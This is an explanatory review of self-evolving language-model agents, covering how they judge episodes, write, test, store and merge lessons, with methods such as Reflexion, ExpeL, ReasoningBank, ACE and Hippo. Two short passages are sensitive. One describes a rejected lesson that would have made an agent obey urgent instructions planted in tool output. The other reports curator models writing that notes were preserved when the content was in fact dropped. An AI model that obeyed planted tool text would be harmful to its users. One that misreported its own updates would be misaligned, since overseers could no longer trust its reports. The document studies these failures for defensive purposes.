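# Self-evolving AI agents: learning skills from experience and learning how to learn

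## What it means for an agent to learn from experience

A self-evolving agent is an AI system, built on a large language model, whose experience on past tasks lastingly changes how it handles later ones. The change may be as small as adding a sentence to a text file or as large as retraining the model. Most of these systems are a few years old, but the idea behind them is older than language models. Its most ambitious part, that a machine might learn how to learn, goes back at least to the 1980s.

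A language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model's output specifies an action, such as opening a web page or running a command, a tool carries out the action, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. The harness is everything around the model that makes this loop work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$. $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds to an input. $\Sigma$ is the harness, which the paper calls the "scaffold" and divides into prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

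An episode is one attempt at one task, from start to finish, and a trajectory is the full record of an episode. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) writes the trajectory as $\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots)$, where observations alternate with actions. Feedback is any signal about how the episode went. It can come from outside the agent, such as a test result, or from inside, as when a model grades its own work.

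An agent with fixed weights starts each task afresh because its model is what Ren and colleagues call a "stateless inference engine". The model's output depends only on its weights and the current input text. That text grows during an episode, so the agent can react to an error message from two steps earlier. When the episode ends, the harness typically discards the text, and the next episode starts with the same weights and the same starting prompt. Information carries over only if it is first stored in a file, a database, the harness's code or the weights.

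### An invented example: filing expense reports

Suppose a company uses an agent to file expense reports. The agent enters an employee's receipts in a web form, and the finance system either accepts the report or rejects it with a short reason. On Monday the agent enters a €230 hotel bill as lodging. The system rejects the report because €18 of the bill was for breakfast, which belongs under meals. The agent splits the bill into two lines and resubmits the report, and the system accepts it. On Thursday the agent makes the same mistake with another employee's bill from a different hotel, gets the same rejection and has to work out the same fix, as it will again next week.

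An engineer then adds a notes file. After each episode, the harness gives the model the trajectory and asks it for a lesson, a short statement meant to guide later episodes. The harness saves the lessons in the file and adds them to the prompt at the start of each new episode. After another hotel bill is rejected, the model writes the lesson "On the travel form, enter hotel breakfast under meals." The next hotel bill passes on the first attempt.

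Some weeks later the agent has to fill in a form for conference fees, which it has never done before. The invoice covers registration and a €45 dinner. No lesson mentions conferences, but the hotel lesson is in the agent's prompt, so it splits the invoice, and the finance system accepts it. The fix has transferred to a new kind of task. It might also have failed, since another form could well require the whole invoice on one line.

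By the end of the quarter the file holds sixty lessons, most of them about a single field on a single form. The agent reviews its old trajectories and finds that these narrow lessons rarely helped with an unfamiliar form, but the few that recorded the reason for a rejection often did. It rewrites its instruction for drawing lessons so that it must state the rule behind the rejection, specify which forms the rule covers, and check the rule against an accepted report before saving it. When a form for relocation costs arrives, the agent masters it after two rejections, where earlier new forms had taken about six. Besides learning about expenses, the agent has changed how it learns, which is called learning how to learn, or meta-learning.

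### The update rule and what it changes

All of this fits one formula:

$$S_{t+1} = U(S_t, \tau_t, f_t)$$

The agent state $S_t$ is the part of the agent that persists between episodes and can change. After episode $t$, with trajectory $\tau_t$ and feedback $f_t$, the update rule $U$ produces $S_{t+1}$, the state at the start of the next episode. In the example, $S$ is the notes file, $f$ is the acceptance or rejection, and $U$ is the step in which the model reads the trajectory and writes a lesson. That step did not happen between Monday and Thursday, so $S_{t+1}$ equalled $S_t$.

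At the end of the quarter, $U$ itself changed. We can describe this change with a second rule that acts on $U$. But if the agent can edit the file that contains the instruction for writing lessons, then part of $U$ is already inside $S$, and $U$ can act on itself. Ren and colleagues treat this loop, in which the improver changes along with the thing it improves, as the central case of self-improvement. Researchers have built systems of this kind. *Predict Before You Modify* (Zhao, 2026) describes one that revises how it proposes changes to itself.

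The agent state can take several forms, of which a lesson is the lightest. The expense agent could also save a skill, a reusable procedure such as a script that takes any hotel bill and returns the correct lines. It could change the harness's code so that a check for mixed bills runs before every submission. Or its developers could train the model on a thousand accepted reports until it splits bills without a note in the prompt. Ren and colleagues write that changes to the harness are usually quicker to make and easier to undo, but depend more on context. Changes to the weights take longer and require more computation, but alter the model's behaviour globally and stably. Because a habit trained into the weights isn't stored as a separate line of text, it can't simply be deleted as a bad lesson can.

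*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) adopts Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook definition of learning, under which an algorithm learns if, for a given task, training experience and performance measure, its performance at the task improves with experience. Storage alone does not meet this definition, because an agent whose harness saved every trajectory in full would act exactly as before if nothing read them back. The definition is still broader than one might like. Riddle (1998) observes in course notes that it covers rote learning, caching, and a database that answers queries better because users have updated its entries. The first hotel bill that the expense agent filed with the lesson in its prompt is close to the database case, since the agent had a stored answer to the same problem on the same form. The conference invoice is more interesting because the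 file held no answer to look up.

A change in the state also does not guarantee an improvement. Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had models repeatedly rewrite expert-written skills with no task, run or judgement to guide them. After thirty rounds, agents using those skills scored 15 points lower on average on the benchmark SkillsBench. In the formula, $S$ kept changing while $\tau$ and $f$ were empty.

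### Which agents count as self-evolving

Gao and colleagues, in the January 2026 version of their survey, define a self-evolving agent operationally as one that modifies its weights, context (prompts and memory), tools or architecture using its own trajectories or feedback, with the explicit objective of improving future performance. They add three criteria. The updates must depend on experience and target the agent's own weak points, which excludes generic synthetic training data. The updates must also persistently change how the agent acts. Finally, the agent must have some means of exploring or starting its own learning, even if it also uses data that others collected.

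The third criterion is the hardest to apply. In the second week, the expense agent writes a lesson because an engineer set up the harness to prompt for one, and it does not seek out practice. Gao and colleagues handle such cases by placing systems on a range instead of drawing a rigid line. The range runs from "proto-evolution", where, for instance, feedback drives repeated changes to a prompt, to "strong self-evolution", where the agent diagnoses and reconfigures itself without human involvement. They write that full autonomy is still an aspiration, not the norm.

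The definition also depends on an objective, and an agent can have the objective of improving and still get worse. It can therefore be self-evolving in this sense without having learned anything in Mitchell's sense. Gao and colleagues define success with a separate formula. For a sequence of tasks $\mathcal{T}_0, \ldots, \mathcal{T}_n$, the designer should choose the update rule that maximises the agent's total score, $\sum_j \text{score}(S_j, \mathcal{T}_j)$ in the notation used above. The agent faces each task with the state it had before learning from that task, so relearning an old answer adds nothing to the score unless the task comes back. The total also includes early failures, so an update rule that needs two hundred rejected reports before the agent improves has to make up for them on later tasks.

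### Where the idea came from

In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) argued that no small set of algorithms could capture the essence of learning. He concluded that a machine should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, recalls that the thesis applied genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs, to itself in order to evolve better methods of evolving programs, with further levels stacked on top. According to the thesis's abstract, the experiments gave no concrete case of self-reference, and the computers of the day were clearly too weak for the plan.

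One of his inspirations was EURISKO, a program by Lenat from the early 1980s that modified its own rules of thumb. According to Ren and colleagues, its practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned the bad rules by hand. The user therefore supplied most of the feedback for EURISKO's update rule.

In the 1990s the question became easier to measure. Thrun tested several ways of carrying knowledge along a stream of object-recognition tasks, and they consistently generalised more accurately from less training data. Three years later, Thrun and Pratt (1998) introduced *Learning to Learn*, an edited volume on the subject. According to a survey of the field by Vilalta and Drissi, Thrun and Pratt objected that an ordinary learning program run again on the same data always arrives at the same hypothesis, however badly that hypothesis performs, and extracts no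 knowledge across tasks. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) adopts their criterion that an agent meta-learns if it improves on each new task faster, on average, than it did on earlier ones. In the usual design, a fast learner adapts within a task, and a slow learner works across tasks and tunes the fast one. Binz and colleagues call these the inner and outer loops. For the expense agent, writing a lesson belongs to the inner loop, and rewriting the instruction for writing lessons belongs to the outer loop.

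Schmidhuber sets a stricter standard: a true meta-learner must be able to modify the code of its own learning algorithm. In his 2020 account, he objects that people confuse meta-learning with simple transfer, since an ordinary network trained on one set of images will also learn a second set faster. A system can meet either his standard or the 1998 criterion without meeting the other, because his concerns the learning mechanism and the 1998 criterion concerns the effect.

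Recent interest in learning from experience owes much to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay by two reinforcement-learning researchers (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They argue that AI has learned mainly from data that people produced, which limits how far it can improve. Strong models have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve them, and that data can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Silver and Sutton propose that agents instead generate data by acting, because such data keeps getting better as the agent does. The agent would need a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, rather than short episodes from which, they observe, little or nothing carries over.

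It also needs what they call grounded rewards, signals that come from the consequences of an action. A person who eats a cake and reports on it gives a grounded reward, whereas an expert who judges the cake from its recipe gives a prejudgement. An agent that learns only from prejudgements can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. In their sketch, a user could still steer the learning by reporting satisfaction, which would adjust how the agent combines signals such as heart rate or exam results into a reward.

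The essay's main evidence is AlphaProof, a system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof succeeded in a domain with unusually good feedback, where a formal proving system checks every step. Health advice and teaching, which the essay also discusses, have no such checker, and for those the essay relies on argument. The expense agent's feedback falls between these cases. Rejections are grounded and easy to collect, but an accepted report may still contain an error that finance missed.

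### Three questions for the evidence

One test of learning is whether the agent's later performance improves. For the expense agent, one could count the reports that pass at the first attempt. If these are the same reports the agent drew its lessons from, a better score may only reflect stored answers, so careful studies use held-out tasks, which the agent never learns from. An average can also hide a loss, for example if the agent gets better at hotel bills but worse at taxi receipts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) therefore lists retained abilities as a separate criterion from gains on the task.

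Something other than experience may have caused the rise. Rejections might have fallen because finance simplified the form or because the vendor swapped in a stronger model. The direct check is to run the same agent on the same tasks with its accumulated state removed. The evolution gain is the agent's score with that state minus its score without it. This gain can still be due to luck, since an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) compared seven evolution methods on six models, using over ten million model calls, and found that the typical margin between methods, a few percentage points, was smaller than the difference between two independent runs of a single method. A gain of that size from one run is weak evidence that the agent learned anything.

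To tell whether an agent has become better at learning, we have to compare how fast it learns in at least two periods. The drop from six rejections to two could reflect such an improvement, but it could also mean that the relocation form was easy or that the old lessons happened to cover most of it. A fair test would start two copies of the agent with identical notes and identical new forms, give one the old instruction for drawing lessons and the other the revised one, and see which learns faster. Few studies run such a test. In Wen's reading of the literature, agents have kept useful changes and, in limited settings, have improved the way they produce later ones, but no study has established self-improvement that reliably speeds up.

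## Judging an episode and writing down a lesson

Before a model can draw a useful lesson from an episode, something has to judge whether the attempt succeeded. A wrong judgement tends to spoil the lesson, because a model that mistakes a failed attempt for a success will explain why it worked.

### Where the judgement comes from

Often the environment signals whether an attempt succeeded. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores that many of these studies use, the simulator signals when a chore is done. This signal is reliable, but it doesn't identify which actions mattered, and it covers only what the designers thought to check. ALFWorld also gives no signal when an agent is stuck. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a crude rule that counts an attempt as failed if the agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it takes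 more than thirty actions.

For code, an agent can judge an episode by running tests. Tests miss any behaviour that nobody wrote a test for, and tests the agent writes itself will reflect any misunderstanding it has of the task. Shinn and colleagues tried their method on two sets of short Python problems. On HumanEval, 1.4% of the solutions that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, and the method raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, 16.3% were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. Passing a wrong program is worse than failing a correct one, because the agent stops and submits the wrong program, whereas after a failure it can still notice that the test was at fault.

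Many tasks have neither a simulator nor tests, so a model has to judge the work. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the judge gets the task and the trajectory but no reference answer. On the shopping tasks of WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of websites, its verdict matched the true outcome 72.7% of the time. The agent without memory completed 39% of these tasks, so if the judge erred equally often on successes and failures, about 37% of the trajectories it labelled successes would be failures.

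Ouyang and colleagues argue that their method tolerates such errors. They simulated judges of varying accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. The agent's success rate was highest with perfect labels but hardly changed between 70% and 90% judge accuracy. However, random flips are a mild kind of error because they aren't biased in one direction. A real judge may repeatedly make the same mistake, such as accepting any trajectory that ends on a confirmation page, and the agent would then collect many lessons that are wrong in the same way.

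### From reflecting on failures to comparing attempts

Reflexion is the simplest of the well-known methods for turning a judged trajectory into a lesson. It runs as a loop on a single task:

1. The agent attempts the task and produces a trajectory $\tau_t$.
2. An evaluator, which may be a test suite, a rule or a model, turns the trajectory into a score $r_t$.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads $\tau_t$, $r_t$ and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead.
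4. The harness adds the reflection to the prompt, resets the environment and lets the agent try again. It keeps only the last one to three reflections, so that the prompt stays short.

These results come from the models of 2023. With GPT-3, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld chores within twelve trials. A baseline that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven. On fifty hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt. Reflection without tests lowered this to 52%, because the agent could not tell when its program was already correct and kept making harmful edits. Tests without a written reflection left it at 60%, and the two together raised it to 68%. The drop and the gain are only four problems each, but they fit the idea that the agent needs both a sound judgement and an explanation. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, reflections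 did not help, and Shinn and colleagues stopped the runs after four trials without improvement.

All of these scores come from retrying the same tasks. A reflection that records where the lamp is helps a lot on the next attempt in the same room but doesn't help in another house.

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) was designed to produce lessons that carry over to new tasks. Its agent first works through a set of training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it fails, and saves every trajectory. A model then compares each failed attempt with a later success at the same task to look for what made the difference. It also compares batches of successes from different tasks to look for shared habits.

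The model keeps one list of lessons throughout. For each pair or batch, it can add a lesson, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new lesson starts with a count of two. Upvotes and edits raise the count, downvotes lower it, and the lesson is removed when the count reaches zero. One misleading trajectory can put a bad lesson on the list, but the model can vote it down after seeing later evidence. For each test task, the agent gets the whole list and a few successful trajectories from similar tasks, and has one attempt.

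On held-out questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, this raised the success rate from 28% to 39%. On ALFWorld it rose from 40% to 59%. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, but the stronger GPT-4 wrote the lessons. When GPT-3.5 wrote them too, the HotpotQA score was 32%, so most of the gain there depended on a better model writing the lessons. Zhao and colleagues also tried giving the lesson writer the agent's own reflections along with the trajectories. This lowered the HotpotQA score to 29%, barely above the baseline, possibly because some reflections described things that had not happened.

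ReasoningBank drops the separate training phase and learns from tasks as they arrive. After each task, the judge labels the trajectory a success or a failure. The model then extracts strategies that seem to have worked if the trajectory succeeded, or pitfalls and ways to avoid them if it failed. One trajectory can yield several entries, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The model is instructed to leave out details such as particular page elements and keep the reasoning that might apply elsewhere.

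Learning from failures seems to help modestly. On the 187 shopping tasks, the agent succeeded on 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and on 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures, a difference of six tasks. An older method that stores reusable workflows got slightly worse when Ouyang and colleagues also gave it failures, falling from 44.4% to 42.2%, so a method benefits from failed trajectories only if it treats them as failures.

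ReasoningBank can also use more computation on a single task. The agent makes several attempts, and the model compares them before writing any lessons, keeping patterns that recur and discarding those that look accidental. In a sequential variant, the agent goes back over one attempt several times, and the model also draws lessons from the agent's notes on these revisions. With five parallel attempts, the agent's best-of-five score on the shopping tasks was 42.2% without memory, 52.4% when the model drew lessons from each attempt separately, and 55.1% when it compared the attempts. Most of the improvement thus came from having lessons at all, and comparing the attempts let the agent solve about five more tasks.

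*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran all three methods with a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. On held-out ALFWorld tasks, the agent without memory succeeded on 61.2%, ReasoningBank on 80.3%, ExpeL on 82.8% and Reflexion, the oldest of the three, on 91.8%. On WebShop, ReasoningBank came first and Reflexion last, and with the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, Reflexion scored 25.2 points against 41.8 for the agent without memory. No single way of writing lessons is best everywhere, and the wrong one can make an agent do worse than it would without memory.

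### Why one trajectory is weak evidence

A trajectory may contain dozens of actions but receive only one verdict at the end. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for that verdict is the credit assignment problem, and a language model can get it wrong while giving a plausible explanation.

Shinn and colleagues give an example of a successful reflection that illustrates the problem. The agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It finds a mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stands, but then walks to desk 2, tries to switch on the lamp from there, and fails. The model writes in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp first and then the mug. On the retry, the agent again takes the mug first, but it succeeds because it stays at desk 1 to switch on the lamp. The useful part of the reflection was a later remark that the lamp was on desk 1. A reader who saw only the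 failure, the reflection and the success would probably credit the advice about the order of the steps.

The expense agent from the previous section could go wrong more seriously. Suppose it correctly splits a €230 hotel bill into lodging and breakfast, but types €81 for breakfast instead of €18. The finance system rejects the report because the lines don't add up to the receipt. The agent then enters the whole bill as lodging, and the system accepts it because it checks only some reports for breakfast. The model reads the trajectory and writes: "Enter hotel bills on one line. Splitting them leads to rejection."

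This lesson is wrong, even though everything in the trajectory supports it. The agent failed because it executed a sound plan badly, and it succeeded with a bad plan by luck. If it filed the same bill five times, the typing error would probably not recur, and some of the single-line reports would be sent back. Comparing several attempts, as ExpeL and ReasoningBank do, can help catch such mistakes.

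But repeating one task can't show the agent where a lesson stops being true, so it also has to try the lesson on other tasks. Suppose the comparison leads to the correct lesson, "Split breakfast from lodging." The agent then receives a hotel bill that includes breakfast in the room rate without listing a price. To follow the lesson, it would have to make up a number. The lesson should apply only when the bill states the price of breakfast. The agent could not have learned this from more attempts at the original bill, which did state the price.

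### Testing lessons on other tasks

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, did this systematically. After each episode, their agent wrote a free-form lesson $u$. They added it to the agent's memory and measured how the score changed on each test case $x$:

$$\Delta_u(x) = J(S \oplus u, x) - J(S, x)$$

This is the evolution gain from a single lesson. $J$ is the average score that an automatic checker gives the agent, and $S \oplus u$ is the agent state $S$ with the lesson $u$ added. The cases fell into four groups: the original task with small variations, different tasks that needed the same behaviour, tasks that looked similar but needed different behaviour, and tasks the agent had already solved.

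The lessons often helped on tasks that called for the same behaviour. Many of them hurt performance on the lookalike tasks, and broadly worded lessons did the most harm, both on those tasks and on tasks the agent used to solve. Errors still accumulated as the agent wrote more lessons, even when it kept only those that improved the task they came from. Many harmful lessons could be repaired by adding a condition that narrowed their scope, which preserved much of their benefit and reduced the harm.

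Their remedy is an admission test. The model must write each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what to do, what should happen as a result, and which checker can confirm it. The harness then adds the lesson temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on three sets of probe tasks. By default there are eight tasks where the lesson should help, sixteen chosen to break it, and sixteen that the agent already solves. The lesson enters memory only if

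$$\hat{G} \ge 0.03, \qquad \hat{P}_{\text{fail}} \le 0.05, \qquad \hat{D}_{\text{reg}} \le 0.01$$

where $\hat{G}$ is the average gain on the first set, $\hat{P}_{\text{fail}}$ is the share of tasks in the second set where the lesson lowers the score or lacks its predicted effect, and $\hat{D}_{\text{reg}}$ is the average loss on the third. With sixteen tasks in the second set, one failure already makes 6.25%, so a single counterexample blocks the lesson. If the lesson helps but its failures have something in common, the system narrows the condition once and tests it again.

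For example, one candidate lesson told the agent to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request contained the word "reschedule". This raised the score by 10.4 points on the tasks it was meant to help, but failed on three of the sixteen hard cases, including requests to cancel an event or create a second one. The system narrowed the lesson to cases where exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time. The narrower version gained 7.6 points with no failures, and the system saved it to memory. Another candidate told the agent to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It also improved the target tasks, but it would have left the agent open to manipulation by anyone who could plant text in a tool's output. It failed five of sixteen cases, and the system rejected it.

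In one run, 104 of 380 candidate lessons passed. The system rejected another 101 that had met the threshold for gain, so a test of usefulness alone would have accepted them. Those 101 failed an average of 22.8% of the cases designed to break them, compared with 1.3% for the lessons that passed.

The full test also led to better agents, though the size of the gain depends on the comparison. On WebArena, Tang and colleagues report 39.2% with GPT-4o as the base model, against 36.7% for the best competing method on that model, and 39.8% with DeepSeek-V3.1, against 26.4%. Their main comparison also includes agents on other base models, so the experiments that remove one component at a time are more informative. Removing the cases designed to break a lesson lowered the WebArena score by only 2.4 points, but it raised the share of admitted lessons that later caused errors or violations from 3.6%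 to 10.6%. That share was 9.4% when a model, rather than the automatic checkers, judged the lessons. Bad lessons can evidently stay in memory for a long time without lowering the average score much.

The test needs tasks with a reliable automatic checker. It also takes a lot of computation, since the harness must score forty probe tasks with and without each one-sentence lesson before admitting it. Even so, sixteen cases are few. If those cases were a random sample, a lesson that passed all of them could still fail on up to 17% of such cases, at the 95% confidence level. The paper proves a guarantee for a stricter version of the test that uses confidence bounds, but meeting that version's 5% limit would take well over a hundred such cases per lesson.

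### Testing a lesson on the decision it came from

Yin and colleagues propose Anchor, a test that takes much less compute. After an episode, the model picks out up to five decisions that mattered, gives each a credit between −1 and +1, and writes a hint for each. The credit doesn't depend on the outcome of the episode, so a failed attempt can still contain decisions worth repeating. Anchor then restores the exact text the agent saw when it made each decision and computes how likely the model is to choose each available action with and without the hint. The agent doesn't carry out any of these actions.

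Anchor stores a hint only if it changes these probabilities enough and in the right direction. It measures the size of the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. The minimum is 0.05 bits for hints that support a good decision and 0.12 bits for hints that correct a bad one. A supporting hint must also keep the original action as the top choice and raise its probability by at least 4 percentage points. A correcting hint must lower the original action's probability by at least 10 percentage points or make another action the top choice.

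Most of the 2,785 candidate hints from ALFWorld had almost no effect, even though each was tested on the decision that had prompted it. Others had a large effect in the wrong direction. In one task, the agent stood in the middle of a room and correctly decided to go to desk 1, where it would find an alarm clock. A hint that recommended going there raised the probability that the agent would go somewhere from 0.835 to 0.995. Another hint began by stating that the agent had successfully reached the desk. This accurately described the episode, but the agent read it before setting off, and the probability fell to 0.148. Anchor kept the first hint and rejected the second.

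An agent using Qwen3.5-27B succeeded on 73.4% of 402 held-out ALFWorld episodes when it kept every hint. Filtering hints by the amount of change alone raised this to 74.9%. Adding the check on direction raised it to 96.3% and left 41% fewer hints in memory than keeping them all, so almost all of the improvement came from the direction check.

That check is only as reliable as the credit assigned to each step, which is again a model's judgment in hindsight. If the model credits the wrong step, Anchor will accept a hint because it reinforces the mistake. On ALFWorld, the check also compares only the first token of each action, roughly its verb, so it can't distinguish a hint to take the apple from a hint to take the mug. And because it tests a hint only on the original decision, it can't detect a missing condition. The first version of the calendar lesson would probably have passed, since editing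 the event was the right thing to do in the episode it came from. Yin and colleagues measured the benefit on new tasks from the same six families of chores, where a hint is much less likely to be applied in a similar situation that calls for a different action.

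## Storing, merging and using lessons

An agent that works for months may write hundreds of lessons. Even if each one is sound, the prompt for a task may leave out a relevant lesson or include several that conflict. The expense agent had sixty lessons by the end of its first quarter, few enough to paste into every prompt. Sixty thousand wouldn't fit, and long before that point each prompt would contain pages of advice about forms other than the one being processed.

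### Keeping every lesson in the prompt

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, give a model one page of notes that goes into the prompt with every question. For question $x_i$ and notes $M_i$,

$$\tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

The generator Gen answers the question using the current notes. The curator Cur, which can be the same model with different instructions, then writes a new version of the notes. Cur is an update rule like $U$, but it doesn't receive the feedback $f$, so it has to judge for itself whether the answer was right.

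Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 15 of the 30 questions in a 2024 high-school mathematics competition when it had the notes, up from 7 with a plain prompt. It solved 11 with the same instructions but no notes, so about half of the gain came from better instructions. It solved only 8 when the prompt contained every earlier question and answer in full instead of notes.

The largest gain came on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt, 19% with an empty page of notes, and 99% with a variant of the method that also looks up similar past questions. Early on, it wrote a short Python program that tries every combination, then saved and reused it. Claude kept doing the arithmetic by hand and went from 12% to 14%. The Game of 24 is close to a best case for memory, because one saved program solves all hundred puzzles.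 On engineering questions, which have less in common, GPT-4o's score fell from 53.2% to 44.0% with the basic version of the notes.

The weak point is the curator, which has to write out the whole page again after every question. Suzgun and colleagues saw models skip this work and write only a remark that the previous content was preserved, so the content was lost. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more severe case on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated everyday apps by writing code. After sixty updates, the notes were 18,282 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text), and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of the agent without notes. The paper calls this context collapse.

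In their own system, ACE, no model ever rewrites the whole file. The notes are a list of separate entries, and each task changes only a few of them:

1. A generator attempts the task with the list in its prompt, and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. A reflector reads the trajectory and any feedback, and works out what went right or wrong.
3. A curator turns this into a few new entries.
4. Ordinary code adds them to the list, updates each old entry's count of helpful and harmful uses, and removes near-duplicates.

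The same model plays all three roles. Zhang and colleagues report that, with DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE averaged 59.5% on AppWorld, compared with 51.9% for Dynamic Cheatsheet and 42.4% for the agent without lessons. But ACE had first warmed up on training tasks. When it started from an empty list, it scored 56.1%, about four points above Dynamic Cheatsheet.

The design adds input tokens to every task. On AppWorld, ACE raised the agent's input from about 172,000 tokens per task to 366,000. Model providers charge less for text they have just processed, and in a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of ACE's input qualified for the discount, which lowered the input bill by 82.6%. But that saving is relative to ACE at full price, and an agent without lessons would also get a discount on its repeated text. ACE's updates to the list are cheaper than Dynamic Cheatsheet's constant rewriting. On one stream of questions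 about financial filings, ACE cost $2.90 in tokens and Dynamic Cheatsheet cost $17.70.

ACE also needs feedback on whether its answers were correct. On those financial questions, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when the reflector was given the correct answers, but lowered accuracy to 67.3% without them. Having the correct answers matters less on AppWorld, because code that fails usually produces an error message.

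Zhang and colleagues argue that a model, unlike a person, works better from a long, detailed list and can find the relevant lines itself. They concede that some tasks, such as HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions, need only a short instruction. The right length probably varies by task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that revises its own procedure for building prompts, and the prompts it built for different tasks ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens.

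### Retrieving lessons by similarity

The alternative is to keep the lessons in a database and put only a few in the prompt. A small model converts each lesson into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a task arrives, the harness embeds the task's description the same way and fetches the lessons with the closest embeddings.

Xu and colleagues' *A-MEM* (2025) presents a well-known system of this kind, A-Mem. It imitates the Zettelkasten, a card index in which the cards refer to one another. For each new memory, a model writes a note with a description, keywords and tags. The model then selects which related notes to link to it, and may revise the related notes' descriptions and tags. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this revision of older notes is what separates A-Mem from a static archive. Suppose the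 expense agent has a note about hotel breakfasts and adds one about conference dinners. The model could link the two and retag the older note from "hotels" to "meals on mixed bills". A later search about a ferry ticket with dinner would then be more likely to find the older note.

According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), A-Mem's released code makes two model calls for each memory it stores and none when it searches, and the prompt can stay short however large the database grows. Xu and colleagues tested A-Mem on recalling what someone said earlier in a long conversation, which is different from getting better at a task. When Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) tested it on mixed streams of tasks in *Evo-Memory*, the results were uneven.

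Retrieval fails when similarity in wording doesn't match similarity in the advice needed. The lesson "Split breakfast from lodging" closely resembles the hotel bill with the unpriced breakfast, where it doesn't apply. It hardly resembles a ferry ticket with a priced dinner, even though the rule behind the lesson applies there.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, measured how often this happens. WebArena builds its tasks from templates, so several tasks may differ only in a name or a number. They counted a retrieved lesson as a match if it came from the same template as the current task. Among the 363 recorded searches where the memory held at least one match, the closest lesson was a match in 59.8%, and the closest five included one in 82.6%. When a model read those five and could choose one or none, it picked a match in 75.2% of searches. When a model read the whole memory instead,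 it picked a match 47.8% of the time.

That last figure is evidence against the idea that a model can find the relevant lines in a long list unaided, although choosing a single lesson differs somewhat from working with all of them in view. Templates are also a rough measure, since a lesson from another template can be useful. In another 389 searches, the memory held no matching lesson, but a plain similarity search still returned the closest one. The model that chose from five candidates correctly rejected all five in 62% of these searches and gave the agent a lesson from a different kind of task in the other 38%.

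### Consolidating lessons

Wherever an agent stores its lessons, a new one will sometimes repeat or contradict an old one. Consolidation means merging, correcting and deleting entries instead of only adding them. ACE does a little of this when its code removes near-duplicates. In Hippo, a system from October 2026, it is the core of the update:

1. The agent attempts the same task eight times, with the same retrieved lesson, if any, in its prompt.
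2. A judge labels each attempt a genuine success, a lucky success or a failure. For lucky successes and failures, a model writes a reflection on what went wrong.
3. A model compares the eight attempts and writes one candidate lesson, $m_t$, with the conditions under which it applies. If all eight were genuine successes, Hippo skips this step and leaves the memory alone.
4. The harness retrieves $R_t$, the stored lessons most similar to the candidate. A model compares them with it, and decides which entries to add and which to delete.

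If $M_t$ is the set of stored lessons and $C$ is the comparison in the last step, the update is

$$(\Delta_t^+, \Delta_t^-) = C(m_t, R_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = (M_t \setminus \Delta_t^-) \cup \Delta_t^+, \qquad \Delta_t^- \subseteq R_t$$

where $\Delta_t^+$ contains the additions and $\Delta_t^-$ the deletions. The model can delete only lessons it has just retrieved, and every other lesson keeps its exact wording. To correct an old lesson, it must delete the entry and add a replacement. A single bad update can therefore spoil a few lessons but can't wipe out the file, as happened to the notes on AppWorld.

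One WebArena task asks which customer of an online shop has completed the most orders. After eight attempts, some reflections recommended adding up the shop's order-count report, and another recommended counting only orders marked complete. Hippo combined these into one lesson: use the report only for questions about orders of every status, and otherwise filter by status first. On the next task, which asked who had completed the second-most orders, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts, compared with two of eight without memory.

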